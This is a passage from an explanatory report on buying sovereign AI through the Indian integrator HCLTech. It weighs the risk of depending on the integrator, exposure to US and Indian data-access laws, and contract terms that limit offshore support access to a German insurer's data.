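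The disadvantage is that HCLTech has less reason to master any one developer's products. North has its own access controls, agents and connections, which engineers learn by working with them. If HCLTech has hundreds of people trained on Claude and a dozen trained on North, the bank may wait longer for help with North, and HCLTech's salespeople may steer it towards Claude because their colleagues know it better. A buyer can check this by asking how many engineers have finished a North project, how many of those work in Canada or Germany, and which ones would join the buyer's project.

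The bank might also become dependent on the integrator instead of a model. Software such as AI Force or Topaz Fabric makes it easier to replace the underlying model, but the bank's instructions, connections and agents are then kept in the integrator's software. The gateway in Vijayakumar's plan is especially sensitive because every question that employees send to an outside model passes through it, and it keeps the logs. If HCLTech runs the gateway, the company may be able to see more of the bank's confidential questions than any single developer can.

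Most customers are probably better off with an integrator that offers several models, because models improve quickly and the best choice in 2026 may look poor in 2028. This advantage depends on the customer owning the parts it would have to move when switching. The contract should give the bank its connections, instructions and test questions in formats that another company can use, and should keep the gateway's logs on the bank's machines. It should also require HCLTech to disclose any commission or shareholding that might affect its advice.

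### What an Indian integrator means for sovereignty

HCLTech has its headquarters in India and a large business in the United States, so it has to obey both countries' laws wherever its customer is. The US CLOUD Act could require HCLTech to hand over customer data it controls. Section 69 of India's Information Technology Act lets the government order whoever is in charge of a computer to provide access to it or help decrypt its data, for reasons that include national security and the investigation of crimes. Refusing can lead to up to seven years in prison. It is uncertain how far this would apply to a server in Hamburg that an engineer in Noida can log in to, and a customer would be unwise to take that risk with its data.

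Most large integrators have some connection to the United States. CGI, based in Montreal, has a subsidiary that works for the US federal government. T-Systems belongs to Deutsche Telekom, which controls T-Mobile US. A customer that ruled out any American connection would be left mostly with small local companies, which might lack the staff to connect thirty years of insurance records. For most customers, it makes more sense to limit what the integrator can access than to look for one that isn't subject to any foreign court.

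This matters most for remote support. Indian IT companies built their businesses on doing work in India for clients elsewhere, which keeps prices down and helps with night cover. Suppose the claims assistant in Hamburg stops working at 2 a.m. in January, when it is 6:30 a.m. in Noida. An engineer in Noida can see from the error codes that a server has run out of memory, and restart it without opening any claims.

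If the assistant is running but has refused Anna's claim for no apparent reason, an engineer will probably have to read the claim, including her medical certificates, to find the fault. The insurer could send such problems to staff in Germany, or have someone reproduce the fault with an invented claim for the engineer in Noida to work on. The two kinds of support are harder to separate than they sound, because error logs often include some of the text that caused the error. The insurer would have to remove this text before sending logs abroad.

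Keeping all support in Germany is possible but costs more. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty at all times requires at least four full-time employees, or about five with holidays and sickness. A large bank may find that price reasonable. A smaller insurer could have local staff during working hours, one person on call at night, and engineers in India who see only whether the machines are working.

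HCLTech and Cohere have not announced any limits on offshore access for their planned products, so a customer would have to negotiate them. The contract could list the countries from which staff may connect and require the customer's approval for any change. It could also require sessions to be short and supervised, ban copying data out, and let the customer hold the record of every session. These limits should also bind HCLTech's subcontractors.

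Signing with HCLTech's German or Canadian subsidiary would make the contract easier to enforce locally. It would not necessarily stop the parent company from instructing the subsidiary's staff, or stop a court from ordering the parent to produce what the subsidiary holds. HCLSoftware's Domino+ product, for example, includes sovereign AI, and its German hosting partner, IONOS, describes its own platform as "free from foreign access". That may well be true of the hosting, but HCLSoftware is a division of an Indian company, and a customer should still ask whether that company's engineers ever log in to fix the software.

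A contract also can't override a court order. HCLTech might break its promise to a German insurer and pay compensation to avoid a penalty in the United States or India. The insurer can ask HCLTech to contest any order and to warn it whenever the law allows, but it is safer if HCLTech has nothing to hand over. The insurer should therefore hold the encryption keys and own every administrator account, so that it can shut HCLTech out at any time. Owning the accounts would also let the insurer's staff or another integrator log in the same day if HCLTech had to stop work suddenly.
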